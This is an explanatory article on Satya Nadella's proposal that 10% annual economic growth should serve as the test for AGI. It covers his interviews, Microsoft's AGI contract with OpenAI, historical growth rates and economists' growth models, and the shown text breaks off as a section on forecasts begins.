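# Satya Nadella's test for AGI: an economy growing at 10% a year

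## What Nadella proposed and why

In February 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, proposed judging progress in AI by economic growth. "The real benchmark is: the world growing at 10%," he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Satya Nadella*. He had just called a company's own claim to have reached artificial general intelligence "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the usual name for AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work people do, as opposed to a program that only plays chess or only translates. There is no single agreed definition. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT and for years Microsoft's closest partner in AI, published one in its charter in April 2018. Simon Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans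 at most economically valuable work". Patel put a different version to Nadella, AI that "automates all cognitive labor, like anything anybody can do on a computer". Patel's version requires AI to do all cognitive labor, not just most work, but it leaves out economically valuable jobs that can't be done on a computer, such as plumbing and nursing.

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the market value of the final goods and services that an economy produces in a period, usually a quarter or a year. Statisticians count only final goods and services to avoid counting the same thing twice. They include a loaf sold to a household, for example, but not the flour the baker bought to make it. GDP can also rise because prices rise, so economists separate nominal growth, which includes price changes, from real growth, which excludes them. If the value of output rises 5% in a year when prices rise 3%,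 real growth is a little under 2%. GeekWire (2025) compared Nadella's 10% with US growth of 2.8% in 2024. An economy growing at 2.8% a year doubles in about 25 years, compared with a little over seven years at 10%.

### The February 2025 interview

Microsoft had reported AI revenue of $13 billion a year, which would grow to $130 billion in about four years if the trend held. Patel asked Nadella what he expected to do with all that intelligence.

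Nadella started with the whole economy rather than with Microsoft. If intelligence was about to become an abundant commodity, he said, "the first thing we have to observe is GDP growth". He said rich countries were growing at perhaps 2%, or zero after adjusting for inflation, though he added that he was no economist. The familiar figure of about 2% is already adjusted for inflation. He argued that since people in his industry compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, they ought to be able to show growth to match. He put that growth at "10%, 7%, developed world, inflation-adjusted, growing at 5%", which leaves it unclear which rate he meant for which economy.

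"The big winners here are not going to be tech companies," Nadella said. He expected the industries that use AI to gain most, as productivity rose and the economy grew faster, and technology firms to do well as a result. He then made the remark about benchmark hacking. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that developers use to compare their models, and hacking one means raising the score without making the model correspondingly more useful. Nadella objected to "us self-claiming" a milestone, meaning AI companies judging their own work, which a GDP test avoids because they don't compile the figures.

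Patel then used the number to question Microsoft's spending. The world economy is worth about $100 trillion, so growth of 10% means an extra $10 trillion of output a year. Microsoft was spending $80 billion on AI infrastructure that year. Patel asked whether Nadella should be spending $800 billion instead, if he really thought such growth was possible within a couple of years.

"That is correct," Nadella answered, and then explained why he was not doing it. Microsoft had already taken plenty of risk on the supply side by building capacity and trusting that customers would come, but "at some point, the supply and demand have to map". They did not have to match at every moment, but he wanted proof that earlier investment had produced demand before he invested more. To judge this, he watched inference revenue, the money customers pay to run finished models.

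Patel objected that Microsoft had backed OpenAI in 2019, before it had products to sell, and that railway builders had not waited for ticket revenue either. Nadella replied, "There was a lot of money lost." He expected companies and governments to overbuild this time too, and looked forward to renting some of the surplus capacity in 2027 and 2028, when he thought prices would be lower.

That exchange makes it hard to read the 10% as a forecast. In the transcript, Nadella gives no date or probability for such growth and declines to invest as if it were coming, although the episode summary on Patel's site describes him as believing in 10% growth but not in AGI. He came closest to a prediction when Patel calculated that a few more chief executives with Nadella's record would make Microsoft as large as the world economy. Nadella joked that the world would be growing at 10%, "so we'll be fine".

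Nadella expected this growth to take time, partly because people would have to reorganise knowledge work slowly. He recalled that before spreadsheets and email, a multinational put together its sales forecast from faxes and interoffice memos, perhaps finishing just in time for the next quarter. The spreadsheet changed that only because people changed how they made the forecast. He also expected the law to slow adoption, since no society would let a person escape liability by saying that the AI did it. His last reason was political, because about 60% of income goes to labour and in a stable democracy "you can't just have a return on capital and no return on labor".

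Late in the conversation Patel, who had argued that 10% growth would require something like AGI, asked whether Nadella thought AGI was a real thing. Nadella questioned the definition. "Cognitive labor is not a static thing," he said. If an AI agent sorts his email, he has a new job, which is to review the three drafts that matter. He said AI might learn to do that too, but by then "there will be a third thing". On this view, a lab that promises to automate all cognitive labour faces a list of tasks that grows as it automates them. This may be why Nadella prefers to measure output.

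Patel answered that horses still beat cars in a few places, but those places do not provide work for millions of horses. Nadella replied that people have valued "cognitive labor" in the present narrow sense for only about 200 years, and could come to value other things. That may be right about wages and dignity, but it does not address capability, because a system that learned each new task as fast as people invented it would meet Patel's definition however long the list of tasks became.

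### The restatement at Madrona

A month later, on 18 March 2025, Nadella was asked about GDP as a measure of AI at the annual meeting of Madrona, a Seattle venture capital firm. His answer, published in Madrona's *AI, Ambition, and a $3 Trillion Vision* (2025), gave a fuller version of his proposal. He said the standard tests were no longer very informative because models already scored near the top of them. He proposed instead that AGI has arrived "when, say, the developed world is growing at 10%".

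At Madrona, Nadella spoke of growth in the developed world instead of the whole world, even though he said minutes later that this technology would reach rich and poor countries at the same time. He also made growth the test for whether AGI had been reached, whereas in February he had proposed watching growth instead of AGI. He thought 10% might have been the peak rate of the Industrial Revolution, though Britain never sustained anything close to it.

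Nadella also argued that a company spending $100 billion on data centres would need to make roughly $100 billion a year from them. Its customers would pay that only if they got several times as much value in return, which would require broad economic growth. He said such spending depended on "social permission", which investors and the public would continue to give only if they saw "broad sectoral productivity gains that's evidenced in economic growth".

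The reasoning is sound, but it does not lead to 10%. If customers need five times what they pay, the $100 billion has to bring them $500 billion of value a year, which is 0.5% of a $100 trillion economy. Several companies investing on that scale every year would need much more than that, but still not 10% annual growth. The calculation supports the milder claim that AI spending cannot pay for itself if only AI companies benefit. The 10% figure comes from the comparison with the Industrial Revolution.

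### Microsoft's stake in who declares AGI

Nadella had a stake in who could announce AGI. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license "pre-AGI technologies". Willison explains that under this arrangement, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed. Fortune (2025) reported that the decision to declare AGI had been OpenAI's alone, and that Microsoft was said to be worried about a premature declaration.

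The charter's wording is too loose for a contract on which billions of dollars depend. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a more concrete definition the year before. AGI would count as achieved once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total, according to a summary of the report that Willison quotes. Like Nadella's test, this measures AI in money, but it sets a far lower bar. Growth of 10% means $10 trillion of extra output in the first year, using Patel's round figure, while the reported definition required systems able to generate only a hundredth of that in total profit. A company can also earn $100 billion by taking business from others, without affecting growth.

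When Nadella dismissed self-declared AGI milestones in February 2025, a declaration by OpenAI could have seriously harmed Microsoft. His argument for watching growth was therefore convenient for him, but he did not mention Microsoft's contract with OpenAI to Patel, and the argument has to be judged on its own merits.

The two companies have since removed the question of whether OpenAI has reached AGI from their dealings, in two steps. In October, Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run to 2032 whatever the panel decided, and would cover models built after AGI. Other terms still depended on the panel's verdict. OpenAI would continue sharing revenue until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft's access to confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came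 first. Microsoft also kept its exclusive rights, including the exclusive sale of programmatic access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure, only "until Artificial General Intelligence".

The terms in force in late 2026 date from 27 April. Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and that OpenAI will pay a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder also reported its removal. Microsoft is still a major shareholder in OpenAI, and it booked $24.1 billion of revenue from the partnership in the year to June 2026, according to *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026). Under the announced terms, none of this depends any longer on a declaration that AGI has been reached.

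### What the press made of it

Some readers took Nadella's February remark as an admission that AI was creating no value. Futurism's *Popping Balloons* leaned toward this reading, presenting 10% growth as the proof that AI was worth something and then observing that "we haven't seen anything like that yet". It also joined two of his remarks in reverse order, so that the one about productivity suddenly going up seems to explain the 10% benchmark. In the transcript, that remark is about the industries that will benefit from AI.

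Nadella denied that anyone had yet seen growth on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, but he maintained that demand for AI was real. He did not dispute the figure of $13 billion in AI revenue, and he cited inference revenue as evidence of that demand. He also described a doctor who used Microsoft's Copilot assistant to plan a meeting about cancer cases, take the notes, and turn them into slides for her students. Revenue of $13 billion is about 0.01% of the world economy, so AI could have been worth several times that to its users without visibly affecting growth figures.

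The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says self-claiming AGI is "nonsensical benchmark hacking"* stayed closer to his words, describing them as a call for real growth instead of benchmark hype.

### Nadella's position since

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he made the case again in terms of tokens, the small units of text that language models read and write. "The job of every economy is to translate tokens into economic growth," he said, as reported in Arab News' *Economies must turn AI tokens into growth, says Microsoft CEO* (2026). He also returned to social permission, this time in connection with electricity. He warned that the public will not let the industry use scarce energy on tokens that improve nothing, according to PC Gamer's *Microsoft CEO warns that we must 'do something useful' with AI* (2026). He said it would be a sign of a bubble "if all we're talking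 about are the tech firms", as quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Nadella Warns AI Boom Risks Becoming a Bubble Without Broad Adoption*.

Around the same time, Nadella contradicted the head of OpenAI, Sam Altman, who had said that the company had "basically built AGI, or very close to it". Nadella responded, "I don't think we are anywhere close to AGI," according to a Forbes report relayed by Blockchain.News' *Sam Altman and Satya Nadella Debate AGI Progress and OpenAI Microsoft Relationship* (2026). On another occasion, reported by Windows Central, Altman proposed agreeing that AGI "kinda went whooshing by" without changing the world that much. His view that AGI can arrive and leave the economy much as it was, at least for a while, conflicts with Nadella's 10% test, which treats a largely unchanged economy as evidence that AGI has not arrived.

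During 2026 Nadella focused increasingly on who would benefit from AI. In June he warned against a few powerful firms "eating up the economy" (Okemwa, 2026, *Microsoft CEO warns AI's future can't be monopolized*). In September he called his industry "way too self-obsessed" and said that ordinary people want to see benefits (Endicott, 2026, *Microsoft's CEO admits the AI industry is self-obsessed*).

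Then in November The Verge ran a report headlined "Satya Nadella says he's AGI-pilled now" ("pilled" is slang for converted to a belief). In the extract published in Slashdot's *Satya Nadella Says He's AGI-Pilled Now* (2026), Nadella called himself AGI-pilled only about the economy, and asked how "the political economy's organization" would look around AGI. He did not say that AGI had arrived. He worried that a single model might learn from every business it served until it could replace them all, so that human skill "collapses into token capital" and one firm is left.

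In February 2025, Nadella was far less worried about a winner-take-all market in models. He told Patel "I just don't see it", because corporate buyers want several suppliers, open-source models would act as a check, and governments would intervene. He later conceded, Windows Central reported, that one dominant model deployed everywhere and learning continuously would be "game, set, match". By November 2026 he was treating such dominance as a danger to democracy. His concern for labour had not changed. No one could win an election, he said, "if there's only capital and there's no labor".

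In December he published an essay urging firms to ask "how much intelligence the task is worth" before they choose a model, Constantin (2026) reported in *Satya Nadella's two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to AI costs*. According to the headline, he said that AI is already capable enough for much office work. That fits his view, held since the first interview, that the hard part is getting organisations to use AI well. He repeated this view in November 2025 when he spoke of how slowly the technology spreads.

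Nadella still holds that AI should prove its worth in the wider economy, but he does not appear to have repeated the 10% figure in 2026, or to have withdrawn it. The published extract from The Verge contains no growth figure. His emphasis has shifted from how fast total output grows to who would own it, which he discussed in November.

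## Choosing the growth rate, the economy and the period

Nadella named a growth rate but not a way to measure it. Anyone applying his test has to decide whether it covers the whole world or only developed countries, whether to adjust for inflation, whether to use total output or output per person, and how long the growth has to last. These choices can decide the result. Before adjusting for inflation, US GDP grew by more than 10% in every year from 1976 to 1979, and again in 2021, so a test using unadjusted figures could have been met in the 1970s without AGI. After adjusting for inflation, growth in those years was roughly 3% to 6%.

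### Three numbers in one sentence

Journalists interpreted Nadella's February 2025 figures, "10%, 7%, developed world, inflation-adjusted, growing at 5%", differently. TechRadar's *Satya Nadella says AI is yet to have its Excel moment* applied the 7% to the developed world and treated 5% as the inflation-adjusted figure. Gizmodo treated the 10% as inflation-adjusted, and The Decoder reported a range of five to ten percent.

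TechRadar's version makes the most arithmetic sense. Central banks in most rich countries aim for inflation of about 2%, and real growth of 5% plus 2% inflation gives nominal growth of about 7%. The 10% could then be nominal growth for the whole world, since poorer countries tend to have faster growth and higher inflation. Alternatively, 10% could be nominal growth and 5% real growth in the same economy, but that would require inflation of nearly 5% and leave the 7% unexplained.

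Gizmodo's reading is harder to reconcile with the 5% figure. Developed countries produce about 60% of world output at market exchange rates. If their real growth were 5%, the rest of the world would have to grow by 17.5% a year to bring world growth to 10%, and no large economy has sustained that rate in peacetime. Nadella may have been thinking aloud, in which case The Decoder's range is as good a summary as any.

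Nadella mistook a real growth rate for a nominal one when he said in an aside that 2% growth is zero after inflation, and The Decoder repeated the claim as fact. The 2.8% that GeekWire gave for the United States in 2024 is a real rate, and nominal growth that year was over 5%. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, puts real growth in output per person in the leading economies at about 2% a year since 1900, which over 120 years makes people almost eleven times richer.

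The slip is a clue to what he meant by 10%. If he thought of 2% as a nominal rate, he may well have thought of 10% as nominal too, with 5% left after inflation. Real growth of 5% would be two and a half times the current rate in rich countries, but he seems to have thought that their current real growth was zero.

### How fast Britain grew

Nadella suggested at Madrona that growth may have peaked at 10% during the Industrial Revolution. Economic historians' estimates for Britain, where it began, are far lower. Crafts (2019), in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, estimates that Britain's real GDP grew by 0.85% a year in 1760–80, 1.62% in 1800–30 and 2.38% in 1856–73. The fastest period in his figures, which run from 1700 to 2016, is 1950–73, at 3.36%. Economic historians used to put growth in 1801–30 higher than Crafts does, but still at only 2.7%.

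Averages over decades might hide a short peak, but *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth* (Crafts and Mills, 2016) estimates how the trend changed from year to year. In its preferred model, trend GDP growth peaked at 2.27% in 1857, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.93% to 2.61%. Industrial output grew faster than the rest of the economy, but its trend growth peaked at only about 3%, in 1842.

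Much of this growth came from a rising population. Crafts and Mills found that trend growth in output per person peaked at about 1.25% a year. Broadberry, in *British Economic Growth and Development*, gives an average of 0.48% from 1700 to 1870, and argues that Britain stood out because its economy seldom shrank.

Growth was slow because the new technology at first affected only a small part of the economy. Crafts cites an earlier estimate that steam power added 0.003 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth between 1760 and 1830, even though steam engines were spreading and improving throughout that period. Such slow growth is a problem for Nadella's 10% test, because he justified the threshold by comparing AI to the Industrial Revolution, which would not have met it.

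### Where economies have grown at 10%

Several East Asian economies have grown that fast. Japan grew by about 10% a year in the 1960s, and South Korea came close for long stretches between the 1960s and the 1990s. China's official figures show average real growth of nearly 10% a year for three decades after 1978.

These countries started out poor and could get most of the technology they needed by buying machines and copying methods that richer countries had taken generations to develop. Farm workers moved to factories, where each produced far more. Households and firms saved a large share of their income, which paid for more factories, roads and power stations. Economists call this catch-up growth. It slows as the gap with richer countries closes, as it did in Japan after the early 1970s and in China after about 2010.

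Western Europe had a milder version after the Second World War. Crafts reports that West German output per hour rose from 70% of the British level in 1950 to 112% in 1973, growing by 5.83% a year against Britain's 3.74%. He attributes the faster growth of Britain's neighbours to their larger productivity gap with the United States, to reconstruction, and to workers leaving agriculture.

What 10% growth shows about AI therefore depends on the economy. China grew at that rate in the 2000s without AI, and a poor country that did so in the 2030s might likewise be copying richer countries. The United States has no richer country from which it could copy as much. In official annual figures, which begin in 1929, its real growth has exceeded 10% only during the recovery from the Depression and the mobilisation for the Second World War.

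World growth combines catch-up growth with growth in the most advanced economies. Davidson (2021) notes in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* that world growth rose between 1900 and 1960 because more countries were catching up, while output per person in the leading countries grew at a fairly constant rate. Catch-up growth alone could not take the world to 10%. If developed countries grew at 2% and all others at 10%, the world economy would grow by about 5%. That would be half of Nadella's target, reached without faster growth in the most advanced economies.

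### Older definitions based on growth

Researchers who forecast AI used growth thresholds years before Nadella's interview. Patel alluded to the idea when he asked about AI's potential to "10x or 5x the growth rate of the world". World output grows by about 3% a year, so 10% would be a little over three times the present rate, and Patel's "10x" would be about 30%.

The tenfold figure is associated with Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation now called Coefficient Giving. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, the AI forecaster Kokotajlo gives her definition of transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster, provided that people put it to use wherever doing so would pay. Cotra needed a definition to forecast when such software might be developed. Her colleague Davidson reports that she put the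 probability at about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100, and gives the threshold as growth of roughly 20–30% a year.

Cotra's definition is about what the software could do if everyone who could profit from it used it. A system could meet that definition while world growth was still 3%, because firms had not yet adopted the system or the law kept them from doing so. Nadella counts only growth that has happened, so his test measures adoption as well as capability. On his blog, Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky explains Cotra's forecast but defines transformative AI without a growth rate, as AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future".

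Davidson asked in 2021 whether economics gave good reason to dismiss probabilities as high as Cotra's. If economists could be confident that the world economy would grow at about 3% a year until 2100, they could rule out transformative AI, in Cotra's sense, for this century. Davidson defined explosive growth as gross world product growing by more than 30% a year, and he thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause it by 2100. He also thought there was at least a 25% chance that growth would slow so much that the world economy would take about 50 years to double.

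To show what growing ten times faster would mean, Davidson pointed out that Britain and the United States electrified their factories and homes between 1880 and 1950. At ten times the speed, that would have taken seven years. At Nadella's 10%, it would have taken a little over twenty years, which is very fast but slow enough for people to plan their careers around it.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, preferred doubling times. An economy growing at a rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years.

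| Real growth per year | Years to double | Size after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.2 times |
| 5% | 14 | 1.6 times |
| 10% | 7.3 | 2.6 times |
| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 times |

Christiano wanted to make the debate over takeoff speeds, about whether the change to very powerful AI would be gradual or abrupt, more precise. According to AI Impacts, a research group, he defined a slow takeoff as one in which there will be "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before output first doubles within a single year. He added that an eight-year doubling would also come before a two-year one.

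Christiano's four-year doubling is equivalent to annual growth of 19%, and his eight-year doubling to 9%, which is close to Nadella's number. In Christiano's slow takeoff, the world economy would therefore pass through growth of roughly 10% a year before growing much faster, but in an abrupt takeoff it might never have a full year of growth near that rate.

Two researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, used a lower threshold in a debate. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett compared their forecasts of when US growth would pass 5%. Erdil's median forecast was 30 to 35 years away, and Barnett's was 10 to 15. Barnett also thought there was only a 70–80% chance of growth reaching the 30% threshold, even once human-level systems existed.

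These researchers chose growth thresholds to let people compare forecasts or to show how large an effect they had in mind, not to prove that AGI had arrived. Nadella's formula at Madrona was for "when can we say AGI has arrived". Deciding that requires a precise treatment of inflation and choice of countries, which a forecaster can leave somewhat vague when the estimates are decades apart.

### A version that someone could apply

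Under one possible definition, the developed countries pass the 10% test if their combined real GDP is at least 33% larger than it was three years earlier, since growth of 10% a year for three years compounds to 33.1%. GDP in the starting year must also have been no lower than in any earlier year.

Developed countries are the better choice because catch-up growth contributes much less there, and Nadella also named them at Madrona. The test could use the International Monetary Fund's list of advanced economies. Whoever runs it should fix the list at the start, so that fast-growing countries cannot join partway through, and hold exchange rates constant. A group is also safer than a single country. Ireland's GDP rose by about a quarter in 2015, largely because multinational companies moved assets there.

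Growth has to be adjusted for inflation, because otherwise the high inflation of the 1970s would have been enough to meet the threshold. Total output is closer than output per person to what Nadella said. The choice makes little difference for rich countries today because their populations grow by well under 1% a year. It mattered more in nineteenth-century Britain, where population growth accounted for nearly half of peak economic growth.

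The threshold should stay at 10% because 5% is too easy to reach without AGI. The United States grew by more than 5% in 1964, 1965 and 1966, and the rich countries together averaged about 5% a year through the 1960s. A threshold of 7% would be more defensible than 5%, since the rich countries together have not sustained 7% in modern peacetime, but Nadella settled on 10% in both interviews.

Three years is a compromise between getting an early answer and getting a reliable one. The rule about the starting year is meant to stop recoveries from passing the test. Britain's GDP fell by about 10% in 2020, then rose by more than 8% in 2021 as the economy reopened after pandemic lockdowns, returning roughly to its earlier level. Wartime mobilisation could still produce a false pass. The US economy grew by more than 15% a year from 1941 to 1943, so a major war should suspend the test.

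This version does not require proof that AI caused the growth, because economists would find that hard to establish and few other causes are plausible. Kokotajlo, who regards GDP as a poor guide to AI for other reasons, considered space mining, fusion power and 3D printing and thought none of them likely to speed up the world economy within twenty years.

At 2% a year, the developed countries would grow by about 6% in three years, less than a fifth of what the test requires. If their growth jumped to 10% in 2027 and stayed there, the figures needed to declare a pass would come out in early 2030.

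## How much AI would have to change for growth to reach 10%

Patel argued that 10% growth would require something like AGI. He put the world's wages at about $60 trillion a year, and reasoned that AI could add tens of trillions of dollars only by automating or supplementing labour on a very large scale. If he is right, Nadella cannot set AGI aside and watch growth instead, because growth that fast won't come without it.

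The world economy already adds about $3 trillion a year, so growth of 10% would require another $7 trillion in the first year. The gap would widen each year. After six years, output would be about $58 trillion a year higher than at 3% growth, nearly equal to today's entire wage bill. After ten years, it would be $125 trillion a year higher.

Patel's objection is a bigger problem for Nadella's outlook than for his test. A test for AGI should be hard to pass without AGI, but Nadella talked about a world growing at 10% while doubting that AI would ever take over all cognitive labour.

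Nadella replied that labour's 60% share of income "has to be revalued". Work that pays well today may become a commodity, he said, and people may put a higher value on other work, such as helping him with his physical therapy. That explains how people might still earn a living, but not where the extra output would come from. If a therapist doubles the fee and treats the same number of patients, nominal GDP rises but real GDP does not.

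### The growth-accounting sum

Economists use a simple identity to divide growth among its sources:

Output growth = total factor productivity growth + (capital share × capital growth) + (labour share × labour growth)

Total factor productivity growth is the economic growth that remains after counting additional workers and capital, so it includes better technology and organisation. The capital share is the part of income that goes to the owners of machines, buildings and software. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) puts it at 0.42 for American private business in 2023.

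If capital's share of income is 0.4, the workforce stays the same size, and capital grows as fast as output, then capital contributes 4 points of the 10% and labour contributes nothing. Total factor productivity would have to grow 6% a year to supply the rest. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) puts the recent American rate at 0.97% and cites an estimate that the computer boom of the late 1990s added about 0.65 points a year. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), finds that AI has contributed little so far.

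Capital growth of 10% a year would also be hard to achieve. In Jones and Tonetti's model, capital is worth 2.5 times annual output and loses 5% of its value each year, so investing 20% of GDP increases the capital stock by 3% a year. Increasing it by 10% would take 37.5% of GDP, roughly the share China invested during its boom. If investment stayed at 20%, total factor productivity would at first have to rise by 8.8% a year for the economy to grow at 10%.

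This calculation treats AI as something that makes human workers more productive. If AI did their jobs instead, statisticians would count its chips and software as capital, and capital's share of income would rise. If that share reached 0.9, total factor productivity would need to grow by only 1% a year, about as fast as it does now, provided that investors could still expand capital by 10% a year. This supports Patel's intuition that 10% growth would not be extraordinary once most income comes from machines.

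### How much of the work AI would have to do

In a second calculation, production requires tasks in fixed proportions, so more of one is useless without more of the others. AI takes over a share s of the work at no cost, and the people who used to do it move to the remaining tasks. If s is one half, each unit of output needs half as much human work, so the same workforce can produce twice as much. In general, output rises by a factor of at most 1/(1 − s).

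An economy growing at 10% a year becomes 2.59 times as large in ten years, compared with 1.34 times at 3%. AI would therefore have to raise output by a factor of 1.93 to make up the difference. If AI does a share s of all work, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s), which equals 1.93 when s is 0.48. AI would thus have to do nearly half of all work within ten years, including work on farms and in kitchens and hospitals.

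The three-year test for developed countries is easier to pass. It requires AI to raise output by a factor of 1.25, which it could do by taking over a fifth of all work. Growth could then fall back to 2%, since automating a task raises output only once.

Some of these assumptions make the target look easier to reach than it is. AI's work is not free, displaced accountants would need time to become nurses, and production also needs land, energy and machines. Other assumptions make it look harder. AI might speed up research, which would raise the underlying 3%, and firms can partly make up for a shortage of one input by using more of another.

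Economists measure that flexibility with the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of zero means that tasks must be done in fixed proportions, while at one or above no single task is essential. With an elasticity of 0.5, AI would have to do only 28% of the work to raise output by a factor of 1.93, if everything it freed could move elsewhere. Much of the disagreement among economists is about this elasticity and how much work AI will leave for people.

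### AI as a workforce that firms can build

Ordinary investment adds machines but not workers, so each additional machine has fewer people to work with it and adds less to output. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, argue that AI able to substitute for workers would remove this limit and could make growth much faster. Investors could then expand labour and capital together by buying chips as well as machines, and doubling both would double output.

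If AI also does research, growth can accelerate. Erdil and Besiroglu model output as A × K^β, where A is technology and K is capital, which now includes AI workers. A β of 1 means doubling K doubles output. Research raises A, though ideas get harder to find as A rises. Growth accelerates if β plus the return to research exceeds 1. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of 0.32 for that return in the United States, so a β above 0.68 would be enough.

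They also show that growth could be very fast without any improvement in technology. In that version, growth exceeds 30% a year if 20% of output is invested and an AI system that does one worker's job costs no more than about $15,000. That matches their estimate of the cost at 2023 hardware prices, which is based on a common guess about how much computation the human brain performs. For 10% growth in the same model, the system could cost up to about $72,000.

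The guess about the brain could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, which would put the 2023 cost at $150,000. But they expected the price of computation to keep halving about every two and a half years. Their calculation leaves out the cost of robots and treats depreciation as negligible, although chips go out of date within a few years. They also estimated that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could run at most 100 million such workers, fewer than the American labour force.

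Erdil and Besiroglu argue that AI could raise output greatly even if people still do some of the work. If AI does 90% of tasks at negligible cost and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, output rises a hundredfold. Spread evenly over 48 years, that would still be growth of 10% a year. They trust this argument less than the others, partly because nobody knows what share of tasks will prove hard to automate.

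Overall, they thought explosive growth by 2100 was about as likely as not. Nadella expected the law to hold AI back, but they thought regulation was unlikely to prevent such growth. Britain banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, and smugglers got both out anyway. They were more cautious about whether land and energy would limit growth, and about applying growth models to conditions no economy has experienced.

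### Weak links and the 2% trend

The best-known low estimate came from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu in 2024. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI would affect by the costs it would save on them. He took about 20% of tasks to be exposed to AI and expected firms to find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. He assumed AI would cut labour costs on these tasks by 27%, and their total costs by around 15%. This gives a gain of about 0.7% over the decade, which Karger and colleagues summarise as 0.07 percentage points a year.

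Growth of 10% would need about 5 extra percentage points a year, some seventy times what Acemoglu estimates AI will add. But his inputs describe early systems. His figures for how many tasks AI could affect rest on judgements of what GPT-4 could do, and his figures for savings come from experiments with tasks such as writing and customer support. Jones and Tonetti report that two other economists, Aghion and Bunel, questioned some of his choices and arrived at 0.7 points a year. That is still far below 5, and neither estimate allows for AI that speeds up research across the economy.

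The Baumol effect is a more general reason to expect slow growth. When productivity rises quickly in some industries, their products become cheaper and take up a smaller share of people's spending. The industries that improve slowly then make up more of the economy and hold down its growth.

Suppose people spend half their income on things that AI can produce and half on care that only humans can give, and want the two in fixed proportions. Productivity rises by 20% a year in the AI half and stays the same in care. The economy grows by 9% in the first year. By the eleventh year growth is down to 2.4%, although AI is improving as fast as ever, because most of the workforce and most of the spending have moved into care. Output can never more than double. Nadella's therapist belongs in the care half of this economy, so the revaluation he hoped for could be a sign that care is limiting growth.

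Jones and Tonetti call the slow tasks weak links, and assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is only 0.3. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, and unlimited free software would, by their formula, raise GDP by less than 1%. They value cognitive labour at about a third of GDP. If AI did all of it with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by about 19%.

That last figure is surprisingly low partly because they hold the other tasks constant, so the people AI replaces add nothing elsewhere. If everything AI freed could move to the remaining tasks, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, the gain would be 78%. Both figures are below the 93% needed for a decade of 10% growth. Even if AI automated everything people do on computers, which was Patel's definition of AGI, it might not produce ten years of such growth unless it also accelerated research or took over physical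 work.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate how growth might change over time, using the history of automation as a guide. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines took over and when, a step they call "heroic". The results are sensitive to the pace of automation estimated this way. At that pace, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers, but at half that pace, the minimum gap falls to 0.1 points.

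Even economists who stress weak links have a scenario in which growth nearly reaches Nadella's 10%. In their March 2026 draft, if machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth in income per person passes 6% by 2030 and comes close to 10% by 2040. Those dates look too early, because growth in that scenario starts at 4.2%, about twice the actual rate. If AI instead continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075.

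Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth will speed up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, he notes, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, expects automation to come sooner than Jones does, and therefore forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040.

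Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said on Patel's podcast in October 2025 that he expected growth to stay on its existing trend of about 2% with AI. He said he had looked for the effect of computers and the iPhone in GDP figures and could not find it, because new technology spreads too gradually to stand out from the trend.

The American record supports him. Jones points out that the 2% growth trend held through electrification, antibiotics and the internet, in an article summarised in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). The trend has also held since the early 1970s, even though a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of that time.

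Patel replied that AGI would be labour itself, whereas earlier inventions were tools for labour. He pointed to Hong Kong and Shenzhen, which grew very fast once capital and opportunity reached large numbers of capable people, and to the Industrial Revolution, when the growth rate did jump. The two cities are weak evidence about the most advanced economies, because their growth came from catching up. The Industrial Revolution is better evidence that a trend can break, although that break took generations. Karpathy's examples are also limited, because a computer or a phone still needs a person to use it. AI that could replace the user would remove a weak link that those inventions left in place.

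### What economists and AI experts forecast

The most detailed forecasts come from a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran with several universities and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago between October 2025 and February 2026. Karger and colleagues analysed answers from 69 economists, 52 AI experts at companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public.

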